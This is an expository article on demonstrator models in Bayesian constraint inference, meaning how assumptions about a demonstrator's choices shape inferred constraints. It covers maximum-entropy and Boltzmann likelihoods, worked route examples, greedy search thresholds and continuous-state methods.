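# Demonstrator likelihood models in Bayesian constraint inference

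## What a demonstrator model adds to constraint inference

Bayesian constraint inference estimates how probable it is that certain states or actions were forbidden to a demonstrator, the person or agent observed carrying out a task. The method assumes that the demonstrator knows the constraints and the observer does not. Most of the work comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Engineers in these fields often want a machine to respect rules that nobody has written down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway, where a small gap between cars is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and decent weather, but a fast car in bad weather needs a larger one. It is easier to record drivers who keep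 the right gap than to specify a formula for it.

To infer the rule from the recordings, the observer needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Much of what the observer then believes depends on that model.

### States, rewards and constraints

The task is usually a Markov decision process, with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action (the "Markov" property). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its steps, sometimes with later steps counting for less.

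*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) defines a constraint as a set C ⊆ S × A of state-action pairs that may not appear in any trajectory. C forbids a state by including every pair that contains it. It can forbid an action everywhere, or a feature of the environment such as being on grass, in the same way. A trajectory is feasible under C if it contains no pair from C. The nominal reward is the known reward for the task, without any unknown constraint.

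In their illustration, a generic car model allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road stays below 100 km/h because of the speed limit and below 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both limits count as constraints, so the inference does not distinguish what the demonstrator is forbidden to do from what it is unable to do.

A penalty in the reward can produce the same behaviour as a constraint, but a constraint carries over to new rewards in a way that a penalty may not. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two paths. The shorter one passes through a certain state and earns 10. The longer one avoids that state and earns 9, and the expert always takes it. A ban on the state would explain this choice, but so would a penalty of, say, 1.5, which reduces the shorter path's reward to 8.5. If the longer path earns only 8 in a new environment, an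 agent that has learned the ban still takes it, while an agent that has learned the penalty takes the shorter path because 8.5 is more than 8.

Many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that constraint-inference algorithms usually avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is known. An observer with the wrong nominal reward may then mistake the demonstrator's dislike of something for a prohibition.

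### Bayes' rule for constraints

Write D for the demonstrations and C for one hypothesis about what is forbidden. Bayes' rule gives

P(C | D) = P(D | C) P(C) / Σ P(D | C′) P(C′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses C′ under consideration. P(C) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone looks at the demonstrations. P(D | C) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed demonstrations if C were true. P(C | D), the posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis once the demonstrations are in. For comparing two hypotheses the odds form is handier:

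P(C₁ | D) / P(C₂ | D) = [P(D | C₁) / P(D | C₂)] × [P(C₁) / P(C₂)].

The first bracketed factor is the Bayes factor, by which the data multiply the odds of C₁ against C₂.

The observer has the demonstrations D and can choose a prior, but the modeller has to supply the likelihood, because a record of what someone did doesn't contain the probability that they would have done it under a different set of rules. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which deals with the related problem of inferring rewards, describes the Bayesian framework as open to any model of the expert, with each model giving a different likelihood function. The same holds for constraints, so two observers who use different demonstrator models can reach different conclusions about what is forbidden from the same data and prior, even if neither makes a calculation error.

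### Three routes to a goal

In a small example of how the choice model works, three routes lead from a start to a goal, and each step reduces the total reward by one unit.

| Route | Steps | Nominal reward | Cell in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | −2 | X |
| Middle | 4 | −4 | neither |
| Long | 8 | −8 | Y |

Before the demonstration, the observer assigns probability 1/2 to X being forbidden and, independently, 1/2 to Y being forbidden. Four hypotheses are therefore equally likely: nothing is forbidden, only X is, only Y is, or both are. The demonstrator then takes the middle route. What should the observer now believe about each cell?

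Suppose first that the observer uses only the record of visits. The middle route crosses neither X nor Y, so it is feasible under all four hypotheses, and the observer's beliefs about both cells don't change. If the demonstrator had walked through X, the observer could have concluded that X is allowed, assuming that demonstrators never break a constraint. But a consistency check can only show that cells are allowed, so no number of trips along the middle route would be evidence that X is forbidden.

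A demonstrator model adds the assumption that the demonstrator wants to save steps and usually, though not always, manages to. Such a person would probably have taken the short route if X were open, but if X is forbidden, the middle route is the best one left. The middle route is therefore more probable under a ban on X than without one, so observing it should raise belief in the ban.

Closing Y, by contrast, barely changes the probability of the middle route, because hardly anyone who wants to save steps would walk eight when four will do, even if Y were open. Observing the middle route should therefore barely change belief about Y. The demonstrator avoided both cells, but only avoiding X took extra steps, so only that choice needs explaining.

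In a simulation, Scobee and Sastry tried to recover the constraints on a 9-by-9 grid from 100 trajectories of agents crossing from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. Their algorithm missed one true constraint, a ban on the diagonal move up and to the left, away from the goal. An agent heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so they called its absence from the data "unsurprising".

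The same walk would support different conclusions if the demonstrator chose routes differently. With a demonstrator who picked uniformly at random among the open routes, the observer would have equal reason to suspect bans on X and Y, since closing either cell raises the chance of the middle route by the same amount. With one who always took the shortest open route, the observer would be certain that X is banned and would leave the probability of a ban on Y at one half. If the demonstrator took the middle route to visit a shop on it, the walk would provide no evidence about either cell. An observer who assumed this demonstrator was trying to save steps would become fairly confident in a ban on X that may not exist. This mismatch between the assumed demonstrator model and the demonstrator's actual behaviour is called misspecification, and the observer could not detect it from a single walk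 along the middle route.

Methods that compute no probabilities also rely on a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Scobee and Sastry describe earlier work by Chou and colleagues, who sampled trajectories that would have earned more than the demonstrated one and concluded that the constraint must lie somewhere on those trajectories and off the demonstrated one. This reasoning holds only if the demonstrator would have taken a higher-reward trajectory had one been allowed. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multitask Demonstrations* uses a similar intuition to recover constraints that forbid high-reward behaviour the expert did not show. A likelihood adds a way to rank the possible constraints. Scobee and Sastry criticised the earlier method for offering no principled way to say which was the most probable.

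A ranking does not remove the ambiguity, though. Liu and colleagues draw one demonstrated path with three different forbidden regions around it, each a valid explanation of what the expert did. Only the region in the central row accounts for the detour; those in the top and bottom rows have little influence on the behaviour. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the hypotheses include every possible set of state-action pairs, the set with the highest likelihood always forbids everything the demonstrator did not do. In the three-route example, that means forbidding both X and Y, because closing an unused route never lowers the probability of the route in use. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add simple constraints one at a time and stop when another barely improves the fit. Alternatively, an observer can use a posterior to conclude that X is probably forbidden while remaining uncertain about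 Y.

### Where the models came from

The likelihoods in use today come from work on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring someone's reward from their behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that behaviour seldom singles out one reward function, and gave a four-state example with at least three reasonable answers. They therefore proposed inferring a posterior over rewards. To get a likelihood, they assumed that the expert tries to maximise total reward and keeps to the same policy throughout, and they made the probability of each action grow exponentially with its long-run value. A parameter set the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, so the model allowed for an expert who makes mistakes.

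A year later Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to whole paths. They used the principle of maximum entropy to choose, from all the distributions over paths that match the average features of the demonstrated ones, the distribution that adds no other preference among paths. In a deterministic environment, paths with equal reward are then equally probable, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. They tested the method on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles.

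Both of these papers treated the reward as the unknown. Scobee and Sastry kept the maximum-entropy model, fixed the reward, and asked which constraints would make the demonstrations most probable. They tested the method on people as well as on the simulated grid. Sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor, and the researchers took the nominal reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without it. From the paths alone, the algorithm placed an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It also marked three empty cells, and it left some of the obstacle's real cells unmarked because, like Y, they were places where hardly anyone would have walked once the neighbouring cells were closed.

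That method returns a single best set of constraints. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, computed a posterior distribution over constraints. They presented this as new, saying that earlier work had learned only a point estimate. It was the first full posterior in the line of work that began with Scobee and Sastry, but the wider claim needs some care, because the survey by Liu and colleagues lists a Bayesian method by Park and colleagues from 2019 and mentions Bayesian inference of constraints in control theory from 2020. A posterior shows how sure we can be about each cell given the data. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose using this to choose which demonstrations to request next and to plan cautiously where doubt remains.

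Some later work does not score a demonstration by the probability of choosing it. A Berkeley thesis, *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, presents the 2022 method alongside two others. One measures how far a demonstration departs from the mathematical conditions for an optimum, and the other learns from people's rankings of groups of demonstrations.

### The decisions a modeller has to take

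Writing a likelihood in exponential form requires five choices. Their order matters somewhat because, for example, the meaning of a given value of β depends on the choices before it.

1. Are the constraints hard or soft? A hard constraint gives every violation a probability of zero, so one recorded visit to a cell clears that cell for good. Scobee and Sastry's method needs demonstrations with no violations at all, and they warn that otherwise it may learn a less restrictive set of constraints. A soft constraint lets the demonstrator break the rule at a cost, or within a budget.

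2. Does the model score whole trajectories or single actions? Ziebart and colleagues do the first, Ramachandran and Amir the second, and the two can give the same route different probabilities. The available data may also decide it: Papadimitriou and colleagues can use partial trajectories and even isolated state-action pairs.

3. How does the model handle chance? Scobee and Sastry's formula holds exactly only where each action has one certain outcome. Where outcomes are random, a careful demonstrator can end up in a forbidden state by bad luck, and the modeller has to say how much risk of that still counts as obeying the rule. The demonstrator's choices should also depend only on outcomes already revealed, which is the idea behind maximum causal entropy.

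4. What is the value of β, the rationality parameter? It runs from 0, random choice among feasible options, to large values that stand for near-perfect optimisation. It multiplies the reward, so its effect depends on the units of reward. Scobee and Sastry leave it out of their notation and let the scale of the reward do its work. A modeller who copies their formula with a reward of −1 per step has therefore set β to 1, perhaps without noticing.

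5. How will the modeller test the result? In a simulation the true constraints are available, and one can count how many of the inferred ones are false. With human data there is usually only the fit between predicted and observed behaviour, and a good fit can mislead. When Scobee and Sastry gave their algorithm fewer than ten demonstrations and a very lenient rule for adding constraints, its predictions could match the demonstrations closely while a high proportion of the constraints it had selected were false.

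## Writing the likelihood when constraints are never broken

The strictest demonstrator model assumes that the demonstrator never breaks a constraint and that, among the trajectories left over, more reward makes a trajectory exponentially more probable. Scobee and Sastry obtained it from the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues by setting the probability of every infeasible trajectory to zero. For one trajectory ξ with nominal reward R(ξ),

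P(ξ | C) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ is feasible under C, and 0 if it is not.

Z(C) is the partition function, the sum of exp(βR(ξ′)) over every trajectory ξ′ that is feasible under C, up to a maximum length that the modeller sets. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The model treats separate demonstrations as independent, so for N of them the probabilities multiply:

P(D | C) = exp(βR(ξ₁)) × … × exp(βR(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N if all N are feasible under C, and 0 otherwise.

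The hypothesis C affects the likelihood by determining whether the demonstrations are feasible and which trajectories count towards Z(C). The rewards of the demonstrations are the same under every hypothesis.

### How one more constraint changes the odds

Take a hypothesis C and a second hypothesis, C + c, which forbids everything in C and one more thing c, such as a single cell. Suppose a demonstration ξ is feasible under both. The numerators are equal, so

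P(ξ | C + c) / P(ξ | C) = Z(C) / Z(C + c).

Z(C + c) has the same terms as Z(C), minus those for trajectories that touch c. Now divide by Z(C). Each missing term becomes exp(βR)/Z(C), which is the probability of that trajectory under C, and together the missing terms add up to p, the probability that a demonstrator subject only to C would have touched c. Therefore

Z(C + c) / Z(C) = 1 − p,

and the Bayes factor in favour of the extra constraint is 1/(1 − p). Avoiding a cell that half of all demonstrators would have crossed doubles the odds that it is forbidden. If nine in ten would have crossed it, the odds go up tenfold, and if one in a hundred would have, they go up by about 1 percent. N demonstrations between the same two points give 1/(1 − p)^N. If the start or the destination varies, each demonstration has its own p, and the factors multiply.

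It takes one more step to get from here to a probability. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, considered the case in which there is at most one constraint and the observer already knows which one it would be. With a prior P(c), and N demonstrations that all avoid c, Bayes' rule gives

P(c | D) = P(c) / [P(c) + (1 − p)^N (1 − P(c))].

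The formula in the paper has a minus sign in the denominator, apparently by mistake. With a minus, the result can exceed 1.

The reward of the demonstrated trajectory cancels out when two constraint hypotheses are compared under the same demonstrator model. If the demonstrator in the three-route example had taken the eight-step route instead of the four-step one, the evidence for a ban on X would be the same, because both routes avoid X. A person watching would probably see the longer detour as stronger evidence for the ban, or would begin to doubt that the demonstrator was trying to save steps. That doubt is about the demonstrator model, so it doesn't affect a comparison between hypotheses that share the model.

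### The three routes at β = 1

The short, middle and long routes have rewards of −2, −4 and −8, so at β = 1 their weights are e⁻² ≈ 0.1353, e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0183 and e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003. Z(C) is the sum of the weights of the open routes. Each of the four hypotheses has a prior probability of 1/4, and the demonstrator takes the middle route once.

| Forbidden | Z(C) | Probability of the middle route | Posterior after one walk |
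|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1540 | 0.119 | 0.054 |
| X | 0.0187 | 0.982 | 0.442 |
| Y | 0.1537 | 0.119 | 0.054 |
| X and Y | 0.0183 | 1 | 0.450 |

With nothing forbidden, a demonstrator would cross X with probability 0.1353/0.1540 ≈ 0.879. Seeing the demonstrator avoid X therefore multiplies the odds of a ban on X by 1/(1 − 0.879), or about 8.26. The probability of crossing Y is 0.0022, so the odds of a ban on Y rise by a factor of only 1.002. If X is already forbidden, only the middle and long routes remain, so the probability of crossing Y rises to 0.018 and the factor to 1.018. Summing the rows of the table gives a probability of 0.893 for a ban on X and 0.504 for a ban on Y, both up from 0.5.

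After ten walks along the middle route, the odds that X is forbidden have grown by a factor of about 1.5 billion. Given that X is forbidden, the odds that Y is also forbidden have grown by a factor of 1.018 to the tenth power, or about 1.20, which raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.545. Raising it to 0.95 would take 163 such walks in total.

The value of p for one cell depends on which other cells the hypothesis already forbids, and forbidding another cell can raise or lower it. X and Y lie on competing routes, so forbidding one raises p for the other. If two cells lie in sequence on the same path, forbidding the first cuts off the second. Then p for the second falls to zero, and no number of demonstrations can provide evidence about whether it is also forbidden.

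### One violation removes a hypothesis

Suppose the demonstrator walks through X on the eleventh trip. Every hypothesis that includes a ban on X then has probability zero, however probable it was before. The probability of a ban on Y also falls, from 0.545 to 0.506, because its earlier rise depended on X being banned.

Assigning zero likelihood to any constraint that a demonstration violates is correct if demonstrators never break constraints and the record is accurate. If a position sensor is off by half a cell, one bad reading can permanently rule out the true constraint, however much other evidence supports it. Broader constraints are easier to eliminate this way. A ban on all grass is ruled out the first time someone clips the edge of a lawn, although bans on individual grassy cells that nobody crossed survive. A grid that doesn't line up with the true boundary causes a similar problem,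 because when a demonstrator crosses the permitted corner of a cell, the model treats the whole cell as permitted. Models that tolerate some violations avoid these problems but need further assumptions about how often people break rules and why.

### Why the likelihood alone forbids everything unvisited

Since p is a probability, 1/(1 − p) is never less than 1, so the likelihood alone always favours forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do. Something else must limit the size of the constraint set.

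In a Bayesian method, the prior does this. If each cell has an independent prior probability q of being forbidden, adding a cell to a hypothesis multiplies the hypothesis's prior by q/(1 − q). At q = 1/2 that ratio is 1, so the prior does not penalize extra cells, and the most probable single hypothesis in the table forbids both. The probabilities for individual cells are more sensible, but at q = 1/2 no unvisited cell can drop below one half. A robot that avoided every cell "more likely forbidden than not" would therefore still avoid everywhere the demonstrator could have gone but had not. With q = 0.1, the probability that X is forbidden is 48 percent after one walk along the middle route and 88 percent after a second, while the probability for Y stays close to 10 percent.

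Other methods penalise the size of the constraint set directly. Liu and colleagues write the objective as the logarithm of the probability that the constraints eliminate, minus α times the number of constraints, where the modeller picks α. As written, the empty set scores minus infinity because it eliminates nothing, so any set that eliminates some probability scores higher. The objective also leaves out the number of demonstrations, so in the three-route example any α above about 0.0025 keeps Y out of the answer, whether there has been one walk or a million.

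Scobee and Sastry considered a size penalty but worried about the number of combinations to search. They also discussed limiting the search to a library of plausible constraints, which McPherson and colleagues had built in earlier work by calculating which regions were likely to be unsafe. They chose a greedy search over individual states, actions and features. In each round, the algorithm picks the candidate that eliminates the most remaining probability without ruling out any demonstration, adds it to the set, and recomputes. Finding the best combination is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. After two rounds, the greedy search is guaranteed to have eliminated at least 75 percent as much probability as the best possible pair. After any number of rounds, it is guaranteed to have eliminated at least about 63 percent as much as the best set of the same size.

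Scobee and Sastry decide when to stop adding constraints by measuring the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrated and predicted distributions of trajectories. This is the average of log(observed frequency / predicted probability) over the demonstrations. If violating a constraint c has probability p under the current model, adding c multiplies the predicted probability of every demonstration by 1/(1 − p), so the divergence falls by −log(1 − p). With a threshold of d on this improvement, the algorithm therefore forbids an unvisited cell if more than a share 1 − e^(−d) of demonstrators would otherwise have touched it.

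| Threshold d | Smallest p at which an unvisited cell becomes a constraint |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 86% |

Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations. One threshold can therefore be used for data sets of different sizes, but the rule does not account for the amount of evidence. Suppose 10 percent of demonstrators would cross a cell. If a single demonstration misses it, the odds of a ban rise by a factor of only 1.11, yet at a threshold of 0.1 the cell already qualifies as a candidate to add. If 100 demonstrations all miss it, the factor is about 38,000, and the result is the same. A cell that 5 percent would cross does not qualify in either case, even though 100 demonstrations that all miss it would multiply the odds by about 170.

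### Computing p on a grid

The three-route example has few enough trajectories to list. A real grid has far too many, so Scobee and Sastry compute p in two passes over the states.

They first remove dead ends. Forbidding a state means removing every action that leads into it. If this leaves another state with no actions, they also remove the actions leading into that state, and they repeat this until there is nothing left to remove.

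The backward pass starts from the last time step. For each state and number of steps remaining, it sums exp(βR) over all feasible ways of finishing from there, without enumerating them. Each allowed action's term is exp(β × immediate reward) times the total already computed for the state it leads to, and the new total is the sum of these terms. An action's probability is its term divided by that total. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory gives exp(βR)/Z(C), because the total in each numerator cancels the denominator at the next step, leaving only the starting state's total, which is Z(C).

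The forward pass then follows the resulting policy from the start, tracking the probability of being in each state at each step. An earlier forward pass by Ziebart and colleagues computes the expected number of visits to a cell, whereas p is the probability of at least one visit. If a tenth of trajectories cross a cell twice each and the rest never cross it, the expected number of visits is 0.2 while p is 0.1. Where agents linger in a cell, the expected number can exceed 1, so using it as p could make 1 − p negative. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm therefore also tracks, for every state and candidate constraint, the probability of being in that state now and having already touched the candidate. At each step, only trajectories that haven't yet touched the candidate can add to its total. Summing over states at the end gives p for every candidate at once. The greedy search repeats both passes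 after adding each constraint, because the new constraint changes the demonstrator's expected behaviour.

The maximum trajectory length can greatly change which constraints are inferred. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, β is 1, and the agent can move in four directions on a large open grid. Each extra step multiplies a route's weight by 1/e, about 0.37, but multiplies the number of routes by nearly four. Long, aimless walks then hold most of the total weight, and their share grows as the limit increases. These walks touch many cells, so p becomes large almost everywhere and every unvisited cell looks like a possible constraint. A modeller can check for this by sampling a few trajectories from the policy and seeing whether they resemble anything a demonstrator would do.

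### Tests on a grid and on people

In Scobee and Sastry's simulation on the 9-by-9 grid, agents could move in eight directions and the reward was minus the distance travelled. The true environment had constraints on states, actions and features of the ground. Given 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm first identified a forbidden feature, then an action, then states. It missed the ban on moving up and to the left, for which p is close to zero.

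They then varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, with ten independent sets of trajectories for each setting, and measured the proportion of selected constraints that were false. This proportion fell with more demonstrations and rose with a more lenient threshold. Both trends follow from the 1/(1 − p) result. An open cell that a share p of demonstrators would cross stays unvisited in N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.1, this probability is 59 percent for five demonstrations, 35 percent for ten, and about 1 in 38,000 for a hundred. With few demonstrations, many open cells stay unvisited and can pass a lenient threshold, so they are wrongly selected as constraints.

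The simulated agents drew their routes from the model's own distribution, so that experiment tests the search procedure but assumes the demonstrator model is correct. The experiment in which 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle is a better test of the model. Learning the nominal reward from walks without the obstacle also fixed the scale of the reward, and so the role of β. A more lenient threshold would have marked more of the real obstacle, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it could also have added to the three false constraints. They don't explain those three, but chance could account for some of them. If each volunteer walked once, an open cell that a tenth of them would normally cross had an 18.5 percent probability of staying empty. People also tend to leave some room around an obstacle, which the model doesn't account for.

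*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) extends this likelihood to demonstrators who want different things but face the same constraints. The extended likelihood is a weighted average of maximum-entropy likelihoods, one for each type of demonstrator, each with its own reward and partition function. The method estimates the rewards and the share of each type along with the constraints, which it adds by the same greedy search. In the paper's test world, some simulated walkers prefer grass and others prefer rocks, but none can enter water.

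The algorithm found the water, but it also marked several dry tiles as forbidden. Shah and colleagues attribute these errors to tiles that the walkers' goals gave them no reason to visit. That can't be the whole explanation, because a tile with no expected traffic has p near zero and the algorithm would not mark it. They note in their appendix that unvisited states far from the good routes hardly change the likelihood. The false constraints must have fallen on tiles where the fitted model predicted visits but none occurred. Over 50 repetitions at a threshold of 0.05, the method recovered 95.5 percent of the forbidden tiles on average, and about 13 percent of the tiles it marked were open. A version that treated all the walkers as a single type recovered 93.5 percent, and 14 percent of the tiles it marked were open, so modelling the walkers' different tastes improved the inferred constraints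 only slightly here.

### Continuous states

Cars and human bodies move through continuous space, where the sum in Z(C) becomes an integral and trajectories have probability densities. The derivation is otherwise the same, and p is still an ordinary probability, but computing p is difficult.

Stocking and colleagues first tried turning the continuous system into a grid. Their main example was a pendulum that has to reach a target angle and speed within five seconds, using as little torque as possible, without entering a forbidden combination of angle and speed. They divided the space of angles and speeds into cells and chose a time step. From the centre of each cell, they simulated the true motion under each of nine constant torques and took the cell where the pendulum ended as the next state. The pendulum may swing across several cells during one time step, so they also recorded every candidate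 region it passed through to prevent the model from allowing jumps over a forbidden region.

Because the demonstrations' rewards cancel, the observer needs only a list of the candidate regions that each demonstration entered, and does not have to translate the demonstrations into grid moves. The researchers used 100 candidate regions of equal size. They recommend equal sizes because a larger region usually has a larger p simply due to its area, which biases the ranking towards it.

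With a suitable time step, the true constraint ranked among the five most likely after nine demonstrations. This held for grids of 100 to 1,600 cells, even though the coarsest grid reproduced the pendulum's motion poorly. It did not hold when the time step was too short for the pendulum to leave a coarse cell, because the modeled pendulum then stayed still. Stocking and colleagues then tested a pendulum of variable length, a standard simplified model of a person getting up from a chair. They hope eventually to identify the movements that patients with back pain avoid. Five simulated demonstrations were enough to find the constraint, but they had no data from patients.

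The number of cells in a grid multiplies with each added dimension. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, therefore drop the grid over states and estimate p by simulation. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy to behave like an unconstrained maximum-entropy demonstrator, run it many times, and measure the share of runs that enter each candidate region. The training objective is the reward minus (1/β) times the log-probability of the trajectory. This objective favors varied trajectories, and the maximum-entropy distribution maximizes it.

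Most reinforcement learning with continuous actions uses a policy shaped like a bell curve around one preferred action. Such a policy tends to settle on a single strategy, such as always passing on the left. But p depends on how often demonstrators would take each alternative, so the researchers used a policy over a short list of discrete actions, which can give high probability to two very different ones.

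By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an estimate of p from n runs is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). With 1,000 runs, the probability of an error above 0.05 is therefore at most about 1.3 percent. But when p is close to 1, even an error of 0.05 can change the Bayes factor greatly. If the true value is 0.95, the Bayes factor is 20, but an estimate of 0.90 would make it 10 and an estimate of 1 would make it infinite. The bound also doesn't cover any difference between the trained policy and the distribution it is supposed to match.

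Simulation works worst for demonstrators who rarely make mistakes, because nearly all the runs follow the best route and hardly any show what the demonstrator would do if that route were closed. Sampling from a noisier policy, with a lower β, and then reweighting the runs addresses this. For a candidate c, runs that touch c are discarded and each remaining run gets a weight of exp((β_d − β_s)R), where β_d belongs to the demonstrator and β_s to the sampling policy. The average weight of the remaining runs times the share of runs kept is proportional to Z(c), the demonstrator's partition function when c is forbidden, which is enough to rank the candidates. If the two values of β are far apart, however, a few high-reward runs will dominate the average.

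On the pendulum, with 10,000 runs for each demonstration, the new method did about as well as the grid for a constraint near the pendulum's resting position, and better for one in a region where the motion is unstable. The training and simulation need no demonstrations, so the observer can do both in advance. When a demonstration arrives, the observer only has to cross the regions it entered off the list and read the top of what is left.

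A test of this method used a one-tenth-scale car, which a person steered by remote control down a track with an obstacle marked in the right-hand lane. There were 28 candidate regions, 14 in each lane, and 7 drives. Given one drive at a time, the method chose the region that best matched the obstacle in three cases and a neighbouring region in the other four. In those four, the driver had begun to turn slightly earlier than necessary, which left an extra stretch of the lane unvisited. A model driver with no obstacle in the way would cross nearly every region in that lane, so p is high for all of them and small differences determine their ranking. The model does not include a preference for keeping a safe distance, so the inferred obstacle moved when the driver kept one.

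## Scoring whole trajectories or single actions

The formula in the previous section assigns one probability to a complete trajectory. A modeller can instead assign a probability to each observed action and multiply these together, as Ramachandran and Amir did to infer rewards. Both approaches use the same exponential and often nearly agree, but the same trajectory can be much stronger evidence under one than under the other.

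For an action a in state s under constraint set C, the Boltzmann choice probability is

P(a | s, C) = exp(βQ_C(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ_C(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over the actions a′ that C allows in s. Q_C(s, a) is the action value: the reward for taking a in s, plus the highest expected reward that a demonstrator who obeys C could collect afterwards. An action that C forbids has probability zero.

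The full probability of a trajectory would also include the probability of each state transition. In the related problem of inferring rewards, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) puts these transition probabilities in a separate product. They don't depend on C, so they cancel from the Bayes factor between two constraint hypotheses, but the observer still needs them to calculate the action values.

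### Evidence from a single action

An observer can score an action knowing only the state in which the demonstrator took it, but needs to know where a trajectory began and how it ended to score it as a whole. The action value already accounts for what could follow, and by the Markov property nothing earlier matters. This is why Papadimitriou and colleagues can use trajectories with missing pieces, or unconnected state-action pairs.

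Suppose the three routes from the earlier example diverge at the start, and a camera records only the first step along the middle route. The demonstrator makes no other choice, so observing this step multiplies the odds of a ban on X by 8.26, the same factor as observing the whole walk.

If the camera starts one step later, it records a person continuing along a path with no turnings. That step has probability 1 whether or not X is forbidden, so the Bayes factor is 1. But the person's presence on the middle route is evidence that X is closed. The per-action likelihood takes each state as given, so it ignores any evidence in how the demonstrator got there. A modeller who knows the starting point could recover that evidence by including the probability of reaching the first recorded state.

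Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each action is a separate choice. Ten steps along the edge of a lawn might each favour a ban on walking on the grass by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of about 58. If the walker decided once to follow the edge and then stopped thinking, the evidence is closer to that of a single choice.

The observer has to recompute the action values for every hypothesis, because a ban on one cell can change the value of actions far from it. Suppose a long corridor ends at X, and the goal lies just beyond. Entering the corridor is a good move if X is open, but if X is forbidden, anyone who enters has to walk back. The ban leaves every action at the entrance available, but it makes entering the corridor much worse, which changes the probability of every action there.

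### When one side has more routes

Suppose a demonstrator at a fork can go left, where one route leads to the goal, or right, where the path later splits into four routes to the goal. All five routes earn the same reward. The maximum-entropy likelihood gives each route a probability of 1/5, so the probability of going right is 4/5. A Boltzmann likelihood based on optimal action values gives going right a probability of 1/2, because the highest achievable reward is the same on both sides. Because the rewards are equal, β affects neither prediction.

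If the right side is forbidden, both models predict "left" with certainty. Seeing the demonstrator go left once therefore multiplies the odds of a ban on the right by 5 under the trajectory model and by 2 under the action model. If the odds were even to begin with, the probability of a ban rises to 83 percent and 67 percent, respectively. After five demonstrators have gone left, the factors are 3,125 and 32.

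On grids, different actions often lead to different numbers of routes. If the goal is nine cells to the right and one cell up, there are ten shortest routes, nine of which begin with a move to the right. If we count only these routes, seeing the demonstrator move up first multiplies the odds of a ban on the cell to the right by 10 under the trajectory model, but by only 2 under the action model.

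Counting routes makes more sense for a demonstrator who picks one complete route at random from several equally good ones than for one who looks at each fork in turn and considers the best way on from there. Both models depend on how the modeller draws the map. If the modeller splits every route on the right into two lanes, the trajectory model's probability of going right rises to 8/9, while the action model's stays at 1/2. If the modeller instead moves the four-way split back to the first fork, so that the demonstrator faces five options at once, the trajectory model's probabilities don't change, but the action model's probability of going left falls from 1/2 to 1/5.

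### Soft action values

The two models agree in deterministic environments if the modeller replaces optimal values with soft ones. The optimal value of a state is the value of its best action. Its soft value is

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)),

which is never below the best action's value and grows with the number of good options. At β = 1, having four routes on the right adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the soft value of going right. That makes "right" four times as probable as "left", as in the trajectory model.

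When each action has one certain outcome, the two ways of scoring give a trajectory exactly the same probability. An action's probability is then exp(β[r + V(next state) − V(current state)]), where r is the immediate reward. In the product along a trajectory, every intermediate V cancels, leaving exp(β[R(ξ) − V(start)]), where exp(βV(start)) is the partition function Z(C). Scobee and Sastry's backward pass for computing p uses these same quantities before taking logarithms.

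A modeller who prefers the trajectory model can therefore still score an isolated action using the action's soft value. If the model has a maximum trajectory length, the modeller also needs to know how many steps were left. The optimal-value version differs in how it treats multiple routes.

Neither kind of value describes someone who expects to make mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two ten-step paths that have the same reward if the demonstrator doesn't stumble. One runs along a ledge, where at each step the demonstrator either continues without losing reward or stumbles, loses 3 units, and carries on. Stumbling is impossible on the other path. At β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a stumble a probability of about 4.7 percent at each step along the ledge.

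| How the demonstrator values the ledge | Probability of taking the ledge | Bayes factor for a ban on it after one walk along the other path |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value: assumes no future stumbles | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Soft value: counts each stumble as an extra option | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| Expected reward with stumbles included | 0.19 | 1.2 |

People who know they are unsteady will mostly avoid a ledge even if no rule forbids it. An observer who models them with soft values finds this surprising and treats it as evidence that the ledge is forbidden, because soft values make a path more attractive when there are more ways to go wrong on it.

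### When chance decides the outcome

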